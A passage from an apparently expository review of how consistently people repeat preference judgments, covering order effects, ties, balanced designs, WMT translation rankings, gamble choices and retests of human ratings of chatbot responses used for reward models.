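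Scores can fall without judgment getting worse. *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests* (Reynolds, 2013) analysed 22 tests in which people rated two products in turn on a seven-point scale. In the 14 tests with published averages, 21 of the 28 products scored lower when tried second. Reynolds argues that people discriminate better on the second product because they can compare it with the first. In one personal-care test, the two products' average scores differed by 0.01 points when tried first and by 0.88 when tried second. But the gap was larger for products tried second in only nine of the 14 tests, which is weak support for a general rule.

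A uniform drop in scores wouldn't change comparison labels, because it would lower both responses' scores equally. The more serious risk is that a tired rater becomes more erratic, which in Thurstone's terms is a larger dispersion. A researcher couldn't detect this from ratings of single samples, and would have to repeat pairs early and late in a session to see whether agreement falls. Practice has the opposite effect. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, people became more consistent over a long run of choices. If fatigue and practice offset each other, agreement would look steady throughout the session.

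### Ties and false preferences

Food scientists measure how much of a stated preference comes from the test itself by giving people two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, did this with more than 2,000 consumers, using potato chips in most of the experiments. The answer sheet included a "no preference" option, but only about 30% of people chose it. Moving the option on the sheet made no significant difference. Offering two or three versions of it raised the total share choosing any version to as much as 60%.

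The usual explanation is that people infer from the question that there is a difference to find. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) found the same behaviour with chips, orange juice and cookies, as a majority reported a preference between identical samples. Asking people to rate each sample separately produced slightly fewer false preferences. A six-point scale produced the fewest, and Kim and colleagues thought this was because it had fewer categories, making it easier to give two samples the same score.

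A statistical model of ties helps to show what is at stake for a reward model. In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model by giving the three possible answers these relative weights:

A wins: e^r(A)  B wins: e^r(B)  tie: ν × e^((r(A) + r(B))/2)

The parameter ν sets how readily people declare a tie. For two equal items the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 30% implies a ν of 0.86 and a rate of 60% implies a ν of 3. On this reading, Jeon and colleagues more than tripled ν by changing the answer sheet. Glickman (2025) explains in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that ν does not affect the ratio of wins to losses. With a margin of 1 and a ν of 0.86, A wins 53% of the time, B wins 19% and 28% are ties. A still wins 73% of the decided comparisons, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

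Many rating forms don't allow ties. If the 28% then split evenly, A's share falls to 67% and the fitted margin to 0.70. The split may instead depend on position, which would turn indifference into an order effect. Neither outcome is certain, because people may think harder when they have to choose.

Comparisons of identical responses can provide a baseline for judging comparisons of different ones. Suppose 200 people compare two identical responses, and 70 prefer the first, 60 declare a tie and 70 prefer the second. Another 200 compare two different responses, and 90 prefer A, 60 declare a tie and 50 prefer B. The difference between the two sets of counts is significant at the 5% level in a standard chi-squared test that treats the baseline as exact (the statistic is 11.4 and the threshold is 6.0). But the baseline is also a sample, so *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*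 (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues) develops tests for comparing the two sets of data.

Researchers also use identical pairs to screen people. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe how to eliminate consumers who avoid the "no preference" option on an identical pair. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that this screening often leaves only 20% to 35% of the sample. Unusual instructions that reversed the pressure to report a preference raised this to 80% to 90%.

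A second form of screening repeats a real pair and drops everyone who changes their choice. Quirk's, a market-research trade magazine, describes a database of over 100 such product tests. Dropping inconsistent respondents typically removed about 80 people out of 250, and on average the remaining sample was as statistically efficient as a sample of 375. The argument is that people who guess pull every result towards 50–50, so removing them improves the test more than the smaller sample weakens it.

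That holds if the population divides into guessers and people with firm preferences. If everyone wavers, the screening makes the preference look stronger than it is. Suppose each of the 250 people picks A 70% of the time. On average, 58% of them will give the same answer twice, and 84% of those will have picked A both times, even though they are no better at judging than the people screened out. The screening has doubled the log-odds of choosing A, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the margin, from 0.85 to 1.69.

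People who are consistent within one test may not be consistent across tests. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks under three test procedures. The group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, but individuals who were consistent within one procedure contradicted themselves across procedures. For products this similar, Lam and colleagues recommend relying on the combined results.

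### Counterbalancing and the order term

The basic remedy for an order effect is counterbalancing, which means showing each response equally often in each position. This stops the bias from favouring either response overall, but the bias still affects individual labels.

In 1977 Davidson and Robert Beaver added the order effect to the Bradley-Terry model as one extra term. If w is the push towards whichever response comes first, the model becomes:

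log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + w when A comes first
log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) − w when A comes second

Glickman applies the same model to chess, where playing White is equivalent to coming first, and writes the push as α/2. Suppose the true margin and w are both 1.

| | A first | A second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of choosing A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of choosing A | 88% | 50% | 69% |

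Without an order effect, raters would choose A 73% of the time. With counterbalancing they choose it 69% of the time, which a model that ignores order converts into a margin of 0.80. The model gets the direction of the preference right but underestimates its strength by 20%. If the order effect w were 3, the apparent margin would fall to 0.20. The margin shrinks because the logistic function flattens near the top, so showing A first adds only 15 points to the 73%, while showing it second subtracts 23.

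Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages corrects this, as in the table's top row, and fitting the extra term has in effect the same result. With log-odds of 2 and 0 for the two orders, half the sum gives the true margin of 1, and half the difference gives the order effect of 1. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes ready-made software that includes the term. A standard reward model can't learn the order effect on its own because it scores each response separately, without its position. The developer has to record which response came first and add w during training.

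A single constant for the order effect may be too simple, because in the music study the favoured position depended on how pleasant the pieces were. Glickman's extension lets the order effect rise or fall with the average strength of the two competitors. Hellström's weighting theory leads to the same form, since giving the second item more weight is algebraically equivalent to adding an order effect that depends on the pair's average quality. Glickman's chess data offered only slight evidence that White's advantage grows with the players' strength, so the extension needs checking on each kind of material.

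Kessels and Mee (2024) warn that randomizing positions, as many experimenters do, balances them across the group but leaves them unbalanced for many individuals. If a rater compares a new chatbot with an old one on 20 pairs, random placement puts one of the two on the left at least 14 times for about one rater in nine. Two raters with the same tastes and the same habit of favouring the left would then seem to have different preferences. Kessels and Mee recommend balancing positions for each person and including order in the analysis.

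Balance is harder to achieve when the items vary in several ways. If the longer response is on the left in most pairs, the labels can't show whether raters prefer longer responses or tend to choose the left one. *Optimal design of factorial paired comparison experiments* (Goos and Grossmann, 2011) describes how to construct the best set of pairs for items with several attributes when order within the pair matters.

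### Retesting in both orders

A rater who always picks the left response has 100% test-retest agreement if the experimenter keeps the original order in the second session, but 0% if the experimenter swaps the sides.

| Rater | Agreement, same order | Agreement, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the left response | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the same response | 100% | 100% |
| Margin of 1, no order effect | 61% | 61% |
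| Margin of 1, order effect of 1 | 65% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

The fourth rater has a real preference for A, yet scores no better than chance in the reversed retest and higher than the third rater in the same-order one. A single figure from either test would be misleading. So would a single figure from a test that mixed the two orders equally, because the left-picker would score 50%, the same as someone guessing. Researchers have to run the retest in both orders and report the results separately, so that the gap between the two figures shows the order effect.

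### Building a balanced sequence by hand

Counterbalancing controls for the position of responses within a pair, while a Williams design controls for the order of pairs in a session. In a Williams design, each pair appears in every place equally often and follows every other pair equally often, so carry-over from one pair doesn't always affect the same pair.

With four pairs of responses, numbered 1 to 4, the first rater judges them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, which alternates between the low and high ends of the list. Each further order adds 1 to every number in the previous order, with 4 becoming 1.

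| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every column contains all four numbers, and each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours, such as 1 then 2 or 4 then 1, occurs exactly once. The pairs never repeat because the steps in the top row are all different: one forward from 1 to 2, two from 2 to 4, and three from 4 round to 3. Each new row adds 1 to every number, so each step occurs once from every starting number.

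The experimenter can also balance the sides by putting one chatbot on the left in two of each rater's four pairs, then recruiting four more raters who see the same orders with the sides swapped in every pair. An odd number of pairs needs twice as many orders as pairs, with the second half reversing the first. Kunert and Sailer (2004), in *On Nearly Balanced Designs for Sensory Trials*, use such a design for five products and ten tasters.

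A Williams design achieves balance across a group, while the serially balanced sequences that David Finney and A. D. Outhwaite introduced in 1956 achieve it within one person. In these sequences, each item follows every item, including itself, exactly once. For two items the sequence is 1 1 2 2 1, which contains the successions 1–1, 1–2, 2–2 and 2–1. A sequence for n items needs n² + 1 judgments, so six pairs need 37 and ten pairs need 101.

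Such sequences don't exist for three, four or five items. In *DesignSequence Page for Sensory Studies*, Nonyane and Theobald report computer searches that found them for every number of items from six to 34. They advise experimenters to assign the real items to the numbers in the sequence at random. The sequences also supply many repeat judgments of each item, but the immediate repeats are useless as a retest when the task is reading, since any rater would remember a pair from a minute ago.

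### What a fixed design loses

Kunert and Sailer worry that experimenters will adopt these neat tables and stop randomizing. A fixed design gives trustworthy results only if its assumptions hold, for example that tiredness affects everyone equally at a given stage. Suppose only Rater 3 loses concentration, and always on the third item they judge. In the table above, this affects only pair 2. If the experimenter gives the same rows to the same raters in every study, whichever item is numbered 2 will be affected each time, and the statistics will not reveal the problem.

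Shuffling the order separately for each rater prevents this, because every item is then equally likely to land in an unfavourable position, but it also destroys the balance between neighbours. Kunert and Sailer recommend a compromise, which is to keep the table but randomly assign its rows to raters and its numbers to items. They prove that, for a broad class of designs that includes the one above, this gives correct standard errors and unbiased estimates of the differences between items if there is no carry-over.

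Carry-over biases ratings even in a perfectly balanced design. If one product in their design for five products and ten tasters adds 10 points to the rating of whatever comes next, each of the other four gains 10 × 2/10 = 2 points on average, because each follows it in two of the ten sequences. The product itself gains nothing, since nobody tastes it twice, so it looks 2 points worse relative to the others than it is. Simulations produced almost exactly this bias.

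In a less balanced design with 30 tasters, a bias of the same size raised a test's false positive rate from a nominal 5% to 51%. These cases are extreme because the carry-over was as large as the whole rating scale, and they involve ratings rather than comparisons. Kunert and Sailer conclude that experimenters should first reduce carry-over through practical steps, such as pausing between samples, and then use a balanced design to control what remains.

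### From tasting samples to reading responses

Counterbalancing, an order term and balanced sequences can be used unchanged for text, since they depend only on who saw what and when. The equivalent of concealing the brand is concealing which chatbot wrote each response, although a regular rater may recognize the style. Merkel and colleagues suggest starting a session with a dummy sample to absorb the first-position effect, and a practice pair that the developer discards would serve the same purpose.

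A rater can look back at the first response on a screen, whereas someone comparing vibrations has to remember the first once the second starts. That should weaken the drift for short texts. Few raters will reread the first of two long reports from the beginning, so their task is closer to comparing tones from memory.

The closest equivalent to rinsing between tastes is a break or an unrelated task between pairs. Neither makes the rater forget what they have read, and they may judge responses against a strong one for the next hour. Rinsing doesn't always work for taste either. Hunt's gum chewers had water and a six-minute wait and still favoured the first gum. Feedback removed the order effect for tones, but it requires a correct answer, which preferences don't have.

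Identical pairs are also hard to use with text. Two chips from the same bag might plausibly differ, but a rater can see at a glance that two texts match word for word, so choosing "no preference" shows only that the rater looked at them. Two close paraphrases would be less obvious, but a preference between them might be real.

Sensory laboratories also monitor their trained assessors. They slip in duplicate samples and check whether each assessor repeats their own scores, tells different products apart and agrees with the rest of the panel. By convention, though, they use these panels to measure qualities such as sweetness and ask untrained consumers what they like. This kind of monitoring suits raters who check responses for factual errors, because their task resembles the trained assessor's. A rater who chooses the more comforting of two replies is closer to a consumer, so disagreeing with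 other raters isn't evidence of poor work.

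## Repeat-judgment studies in translation, text labelling and economic choice

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), later a conference, runs a yearly contest between translation systems. From 2007 its organisers showed raters some translations twice and measured how often they gave the same verdict, much as sensory laboratories slip duplicate samples to their assessors. In a literature review, Abercrombie and colleagues found that few other researchers in language technology report such figures.

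### Ranking five translations at a time

A WMT rater saw a sentence, a human reference translation of it and the outputs of five systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers then split each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. If systems A to E were ranked 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, then A beat the other four, B and C tied and both beat D and E, and D beat E. These comparisons don't record how far apart two outputs were ranked. They also depend on each other, since a rater who misreads one output can get four of them wrong.

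*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the 2010 WMT translation contest, which covered eight language pairs. Same-rater kappa averaged 0.654 and between-rater kappa 0.494. The organisers counted three possible answers (better, worse or tied) and assumed that each was equally likely by chance, so these kappas correspond to raw agreement of 77% and 66%. The retest wasn't always exact, because the organisers drew the systems for each screen at random. A repeated pair could appear among different competitors, which may have changed some verdicts.

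*Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for 2007 and 2011. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) gives averages for 2012 to 2016.

| Contest | Same-rater kappa | Between-rater kappa | Same-rater disagreement as a share of between-rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 60% |
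| 2010 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 68% |
| 2011 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 71% |
| 2012 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 2013 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 2014 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 76% |
| 2015 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 68% |
| 2016 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the kappas. Raw disagreement equals (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement), and the second factor cancels if chance agreement is the same within and between raters. In every year, a rater judging the same pair twice would have disagreed with themselves at least 60% as often as two raters disagreed with each other. The true figure may be higher, because raters who remembered their first ranking would have seemed more consistent than they were.

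The year-to-year changes are hard to interpret. The 2012 figures depend on the method of averaging. Graham and colleagues give overall kappas of 0.46 and 0.28, which would lower that year's share to 75%. The 2012 and 2013 contests also mixed researchers with paid crowd workers, while later contests used only researchers. In 2013, between-rater kappas ranged from 0.315 to 0.457 for researchers and from 0.075 to 0.324 for crowd workers (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015, *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*).

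Same-rater kappa fell in 2016, perhaps partly because many of the systems translating between Czech and English were nearly equal in quality, which the organisers thought had made ranking harder. It fell from 0.694 to 0.504 for Czech into English and from 0.584 to 0.438 for English into Czech. But it fell further for German into English, from 0.801 to 0.552, so something else must have changed as well.

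### Chance, easy pairs and long sentences

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues disputed the organisers' correction for chance, which assumed that random raters would tie two outputs one time in three. Someone who clicks at random on five rank labels will tie them one time in five, which makes chance agreement 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36. They preferred to use the raters' actual tie rate of 16.8%, which gives 0.374. With all comparisons pooled, using 0.374 lowered same-rater kappa from 0.633 to 0.609 and between-rater kappa from 0.487 to 0.454.

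Correcting for chance agreement matters more when judging individual raters. A cautious rater who declares a tie 80% of the time and splits the other answers evenly has a chance agreement of 66%, compared with 37% for a rater with the average tie rate. The same raw agreement therefore gives the cautious rater a much lower kappa.

The organisers sometimes hid the human translation among the five outputs to catch careless raters. It won or tied 96% of its comparisons. Excluding these easy pairs lowers same-rater agreement from 76% to 73% and between-rater agreement from 66% to 63%. The lower figures are the better guide to AI preference data, where one response in a pair is seldom known in advance to be better.

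Agreement was also lower for longer sentences. With the human translations excluded, between-rater kappa stayed above 0.4 only for sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had 20. In the 2007 contest, same-rater kappa was 0.74 for ranking translations of short phrases and 0.62 for whole sentences. This pattern may not hold for chatbot responses, which often run to several paragraphs, because longer responses are harder to keep in mind but also have more room to differ clearly.

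Raters even contradicted themselves about identical text. Two systems translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence, and one rater placed the two copies second and fifth in one ranking, then fifth and fourth in another. Tasters likewise preferred one of two identical potato chips, but the translation raters could have checked that the words matched. By 2015 the organisers were merging identical outputs before showing them to raters.

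Agreement was also low when judges compared two outputs instead of ranking five at once. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues tested this by asking the main developers of two competing systems to compare their systems' outputs, unlabelled, on 63 sentences. Each could prefer either output or call both fine or both wrong. The two developers agreed on 35 sentences (56%). When four more people judged the same sentences, all six gave the same answer on 24%.

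More encouragingly, the two authors preferred the same output on 22 of the 24 sentences where both expressed a preference. In more than half of their disagreements, one rejected both outputs while the other preferred one, so they differed mainly over what counts as acceptable. A form that forces a choice would not record this difference, and it's unclear whether the stricter judge would then have agreed with the other or guessed.

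### Why the contest gave up ranking

In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment alongside ranking. The rater sees one output next to the human translation and marks on a scale from 0 to 100 how well it conveys the same meaning. Direct assessment became the official method the next year. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, explain that raters had found it hard to agree when ranking, and that direct assessment requires them to know only one language. Ranking had also penalised systems that often shared a screen with strong competitors.

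Another reason was the time that ranking took. Graham (2016) calculated in *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides for the conference, that a team had to do about eight hours of ranking for each system it entered, and that about two and a half hours of rating might be enough. The two methods also gave similar results. Their system scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.997 in seven translation directions.

People may repeat comparisons at least as reliably as ratings. In 2007, same-rater kappa was 0.62 for ranking sentences and 0.54 for rating fluency or accuracy of meaning on five-point scales. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues caution that the organisers had changed several features of the task at once, so the difference can't be attributed to comparing alone.

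In the 2016 trial, 1,307 crowd workers rated meaning, and 735 of them passed a first check by scoring deliberately damaged translations significantly lower than the originals. Of those 735, 98% showed no significant difference between their first and second ratings of the same translations. However, that test detects only an overall shift in one direction, so a rater whose second scores were 30 points higher half the time and 30 points lower the other half would pass it.

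Averaging several ratings of each translation made the scores reliable. In the 2015 paper by Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, crowd workers rated 280 Spanish-to-English translations in two separate rounds. Scores based on a single rating had a correlation of 0.41 with the results of the other round. The correlation rose to 0.91 with 15 ratings per translation and 0.97 with 40.

That paper also examined how contradictory comparisons limit the score of a program that tries to predict them. A translation metric scores translations automatically, much as a reward model scores responses. WMT graded each metric by subtracting the number of comparisons it got wrong from the number it got right and dividing by the total. In the 2013 data, raters' contradictions lowered the maximum possible score from 1 to between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the languages. A score of 0.90 means getting 95% of comparisons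 right. For one Czech sentence, raters preferred the first translation four times and the second twice, and rated them as tied six times. WMT ignored ties, so no metric could get more than four of the remaining six comparisons right.

Even 95% is too high a ceiling for predicting new labels, because a pair that was judged only once can't have contradictory labels. A reward model's test set with one label per pair has the same limitation.

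These contradictions matter little when ranking whole systems, because they average out over thousands of comparisons. A metric for single sentences doesn't benefit from this averaging. A reward model benefits somewhat, because it pools labels across similar pairs.

### Text labels after two weeks

WMT raters judged repeated items within a single campaign. To test the reliability-stability matrix, Abercrombie and colleagues asked raters to label single texts and then label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 raters who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

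| Task | Possible labels | Same-rater agreement | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does the phrase refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | – | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The largest gap between the two kinds of agreement (14 points) was in the question of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had instead expected stable differences of opinion to be more common in the first two tasks, which concern social judgments, than in the last two, which concern language.

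The inconsistency was spread across the 16 raters. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points among equally consistent raters who each labelled 200 items twice. Consistency varied much more between items, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, where chance alone would produce about 11. Removing the least consistent raters would therefore have improved consistency only a little. The researchers had already screened the raters by recruiting only people with a 100% approval record on the crowdsourcing platform.

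An earlier study of hate-speech labels, with a similar interval and similar recruitment, found almost the same agreement between raters' first and repeat labels, 74.5%. Both figures may understate agreement in text labelling generally, and the 74.2% almost certainly does because it comes from disputed items. AI preference data may be similarly skewed towards hard cases when both responses come from the same chatbot and are about equally good.

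### Longer intervals, more changed answers

Two studies measured how agreement depends on the retest interval, though neither used comparisons. *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010) describes a task in which people link the characters of a Chinese sentence to the English words that translate them. The researchers measured the overlap between a person's first and second sets of links with an F-score, which is 100% when the two sets are identical. The score was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two and 94.5% after a month. Mismatches roughly tripled between one week and one month but stayed rare, probably because detailed rules settled most cases.

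Answers changed far more often in a task without such rules. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowd workers rated how positive or negative words and short phrases are on a nine-point scale. They rated 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed 37% of these ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and changed a larger share when the interval was longer. The 37% is not comparable to a flip rate for comparison labels, because a one-point change on a nine-point scale is less serious than a reversed preference.

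The same researchers also had people pick the most positive and the most negative of four terms. Scores computed from two random halves of these answers correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings. This suggests that comparisons give more reliable average scores than ratings do, but it doesn't measure whether one person would make the same choice again.

Agreement could fall over time because people forget their first answers or because their views change. Forgetting should lower agreement mostly at first, with little decline after that. In the alignment study, the F-score fell steadily by about one point a week, which looks more like a gradual change in how the person applied the rules. But three time points are too few to tell, and people seldom remember for a week how they linked hundreds of individual characters. A rater might remember a choice between two memorable responses for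 much longer.

### Choosing between the same two lotteries again

Economists have studied repeated choices that, like many comparisons of AI responses, have no correct answer. For *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) gave about 350 business students a series of paired gambles. In one pair, the first gamble offered an 80% chance of $25,000 and a 20% chance of $10,000, while the second offered a 90% chance of $25,000 and a 10% chance of nothing. The first was chosen by 73% of the students. Each student saw one of the pairs again in the same session and couldn't answer "no preference". On the repeat, 31.6% reversed their choice.

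Memory appears to have held this figure down. Camerer reports 13.3% reversals when the repeat came immediately after the original, and 24.1% when at most three other pairs came between them. Separating the overlapping groups gives a clearer picture:

| Other pairs in between | Students | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13% |
| 1 to 3 | 82 | 28% |
| 4 or more | 236 | 35% |

The first group is small, but the effect is large for an interval of a few pages. A test that repeats a comparison within minutes may therefore overstate how stable the preference is. Gambles look much alike, so AI responses could be easier to remember, and a gap of four items would probably be too short for them.

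The reversals had little to do with motivation or layout. Students who played one of their chosen gambles for real money reversed as often as those who didn't. Swapping the gambles' positions on the page the second time made no significant difference either.

Camerer let 80 students reconsider a choice just before they played it, and only two changed their minds. But almost a third of students reversed their choice when they faced the same pair of options afresh. People mostly confirm a decision when they can still see it, so a developer would learn little about test-retest agreement by asking raters to review their own labels.

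Other experiments give similar results. Camerer cites a reversal rate of 26.5% from Starmer and Sugden, and rates between 15% and 30% are common in this literature. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked people 100 pairwise questions on two occasions, which gave them enough data to compare rival theories of choice.

Camerer attributes the reversals to errors and to random answers from people who were indifferent. With a single repeat per person, we can't tell how much each contributed. Many of the pairs were designed to be close, with the same average payoff, and on Thurstone's account people should often reverse their choices on such pairs. But a gamble consists of a few numbers, which Camerer also drew as a diagram, while raters of AI responses have to read and perhaps check several hundred words. Raters can reverse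 their choices for all the same reasons, and they can also misread the text.

Camerer used the rate at which people reversed their choices when shown the same pair of gambles again as a baseline for other tests. The standard theory of rational choice predicts that, across certain related pairs, people will choose either the safer gamble each time or the riskier one each time. In one such test, 83% did. The right comparison is with the 86.7% who repeated their choice when an identical pair came straight afterwards, rather than with 100%, and by that standard the theory looks nearly correct.

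The direction of the switches, however, is evidence against random error. In that test, 14% switched from the safer gamble to the riskier one and only 3% switched the other way, whereas random errors should split about evenly. A developer who repeats comparisons of AI responses with the sides swapped can use the same check. If far more of the changed labels come from choosing the left-hand response both times than from choosing the right-hand response both times, there is an order effect.

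## Repeat-judgment studies of people judging AI responses

There is much less evidence from people who judged the same AI responses twice than there is for translations or gambles. The most direct test covers only 75 comparisons. Most of the other data are ratings, which can change without changing the comparison label, or barely change while the label flips. Suppose a rater scores two responses 80 and 60, then 50 and 30 two weeks later. Both ratings have fallen by 30 points, but the rater still prefers the first response. If the scores instead go from 61 and 60 to 60 and 61, each rating has changed by only one point, but the preference has reversed.

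### Seventy-five comparisons after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used stored facts about the person and the other did not. One participant had asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings. The response without stored facts said it depended on the films' length. The other recommended one film an evening because the participant relaxes by watching TV. The participant rated this second response slightly better.

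Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of the pairs.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

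These intervals treat the comparisons as independent, but each person contributed seven or eight of them on average. If results from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval for all 75 comparisons would widen to about 54% to 80%. Thurstone's theory predicts the higher agreement on strong preferences, but a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p = 0.17). The researchers still treated the gap as a reason to test their reward model only on "much better" choices.

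The 68% also depends on how the researchers counted ties. All 75 first choices favoured one response, but participants could answer "about the same" on the repeat. The researchers counted a comparison as consistent only if the person preferred the same response both times, so a tie on the repeat was inconsistent. They don't report how many of the 24 inconsistent comparisons were ties.

In the main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats had the same rate, about 13 of the 24 mismatches would be ties and only 11 would be reversals. That would be a much smaller problem for a reward model than 24 reversals in 75 repeats. Participants would have stuck with their first choice in 51 of the 62 repeats where they picked a side, or 82%. If the form hadn't allowed ties and those 13 answers had split evenly, agreement would have been about 77%.

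Other features of the study probably raised agreement. "Much better" choices made up 61% of the retest but only 43% of all strict preferences (291 of 673, calculated from the researchers' counts). Reweighting the retest to match lowers agreement from 68% to 65%. A language model also selected each participant's 15 pairs from 100 candidates, favouring pairs in which the stored facts made a large difference. Two ordinary responses from one chatbot would often differ less. Participants may also have remembered their choices, since the retest came only three days later and the choices concerned their own plans.

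The researchers don't report whether they swapped the left and right responses when they repeated a comparison. If they kept the same positions, a habit of choosing the left response would have counted as consistency.

The result is close to that of Camerer's experiment, where 68.4% of the business students repeated their choice between two gambles. The match is partly a coincidence, because the students faced the same pair again within one session and couldn't declare a tie. Still, it provides no evidence that people are more consistent when judging chatbot responses than when choosing between gambles.

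### The reward model and its ceiling

The researchers trained a reward model on 12 features of each pair, such as the difference in length, the number of headings and the relevance of the stored facts. They tested it on people whose labels it had not seen in training. It predicted 72.8% of the 291 "much better" choices. The researchers describe this accuracy as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%.

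However, the formula derived earlier gives a ceiling between about 74% and 85% for 73.9% agreement, so the model could be anywhere from one to 12 points below the ceiling.

Sampling error widens the range further. The 73.9% comes from 46 comparisons, which are consistent with agreement anywhere from 60% to 84%, so the ceiling could be as high as 91%.

Selecting the strong preferences also complicates the calculation. People are more likely to answer "much better" on a day when they happen to feel their usual preference more strongly. First choices in this group should therefore be somewhat more predictable than repeats, so the true ceiling could be above the range the formula gives.

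Having the model predict strangers' choices lowers it, because their tastes may differ in ways that neither the 12 features nor the stored facts capture. Inter-rater agreement would normally show how much this matters, but it can't be calculated here because each participant judged responses to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair.

Some choices were easier to predict than others. The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. The same formula predicts that participants would repeat at least 80% of those labels. The 73.9% average can therefore include both firm preferences and choices that are close to random.

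The study also included a judge that was consistent but predicted people's preferences poorly. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare the responses in the 291 pairs in both orders. It picked the same response in both orders 77.7% of the time, but its combined verdicts matched the participants' choices on only 57.9% of pairs. Always choosing the response without stored facts would have matched 55%.

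### Matching responses in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models responded to each opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds some noise to each person's ratings because it requires more thought than a simple choice.

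Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored near-identical content more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

Many of these 136 pairs were not repeat judgments. The prompts matched in all but one pair, but the responses were identical in only 65, and in 44 of those the same model had written both. In the other 71 pairs, the person had scored two different responses, so the gap between the scores may reflect a real difference in quality.

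Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. The average gap between the scores was 35 points. The cases include the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted all 44 into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no preference to report) | 25 | 36.5 | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules: 89 and 15 |
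| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story: 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. They don't report how many identical responses got similar scores. People were inconsistent on 88% of identical pairs if PRISM held 50 of them, but on only 9% if it held 500. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no base rate.

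The categories closely followed the type of content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges and seven of the eight factual cases as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases on opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories capture something real. However, they used the type of content to decide the category, so much of the pattern follows from the method.

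Some of the 44 may not be retests. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model together, and short replies would sometimes have matched word for word. In one case, a reply to a thank-you message mentions tips on "better investing your money" and has scores of 100 and 50. A model is unlikely to have written the same personal reply in two separate conversations. If both copies were on the screen at once, the gap can't come from a change of view over time. It would be closer to the preferences that tasters reported between identical potato chips.

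### Why one rate is 20% and another 56%

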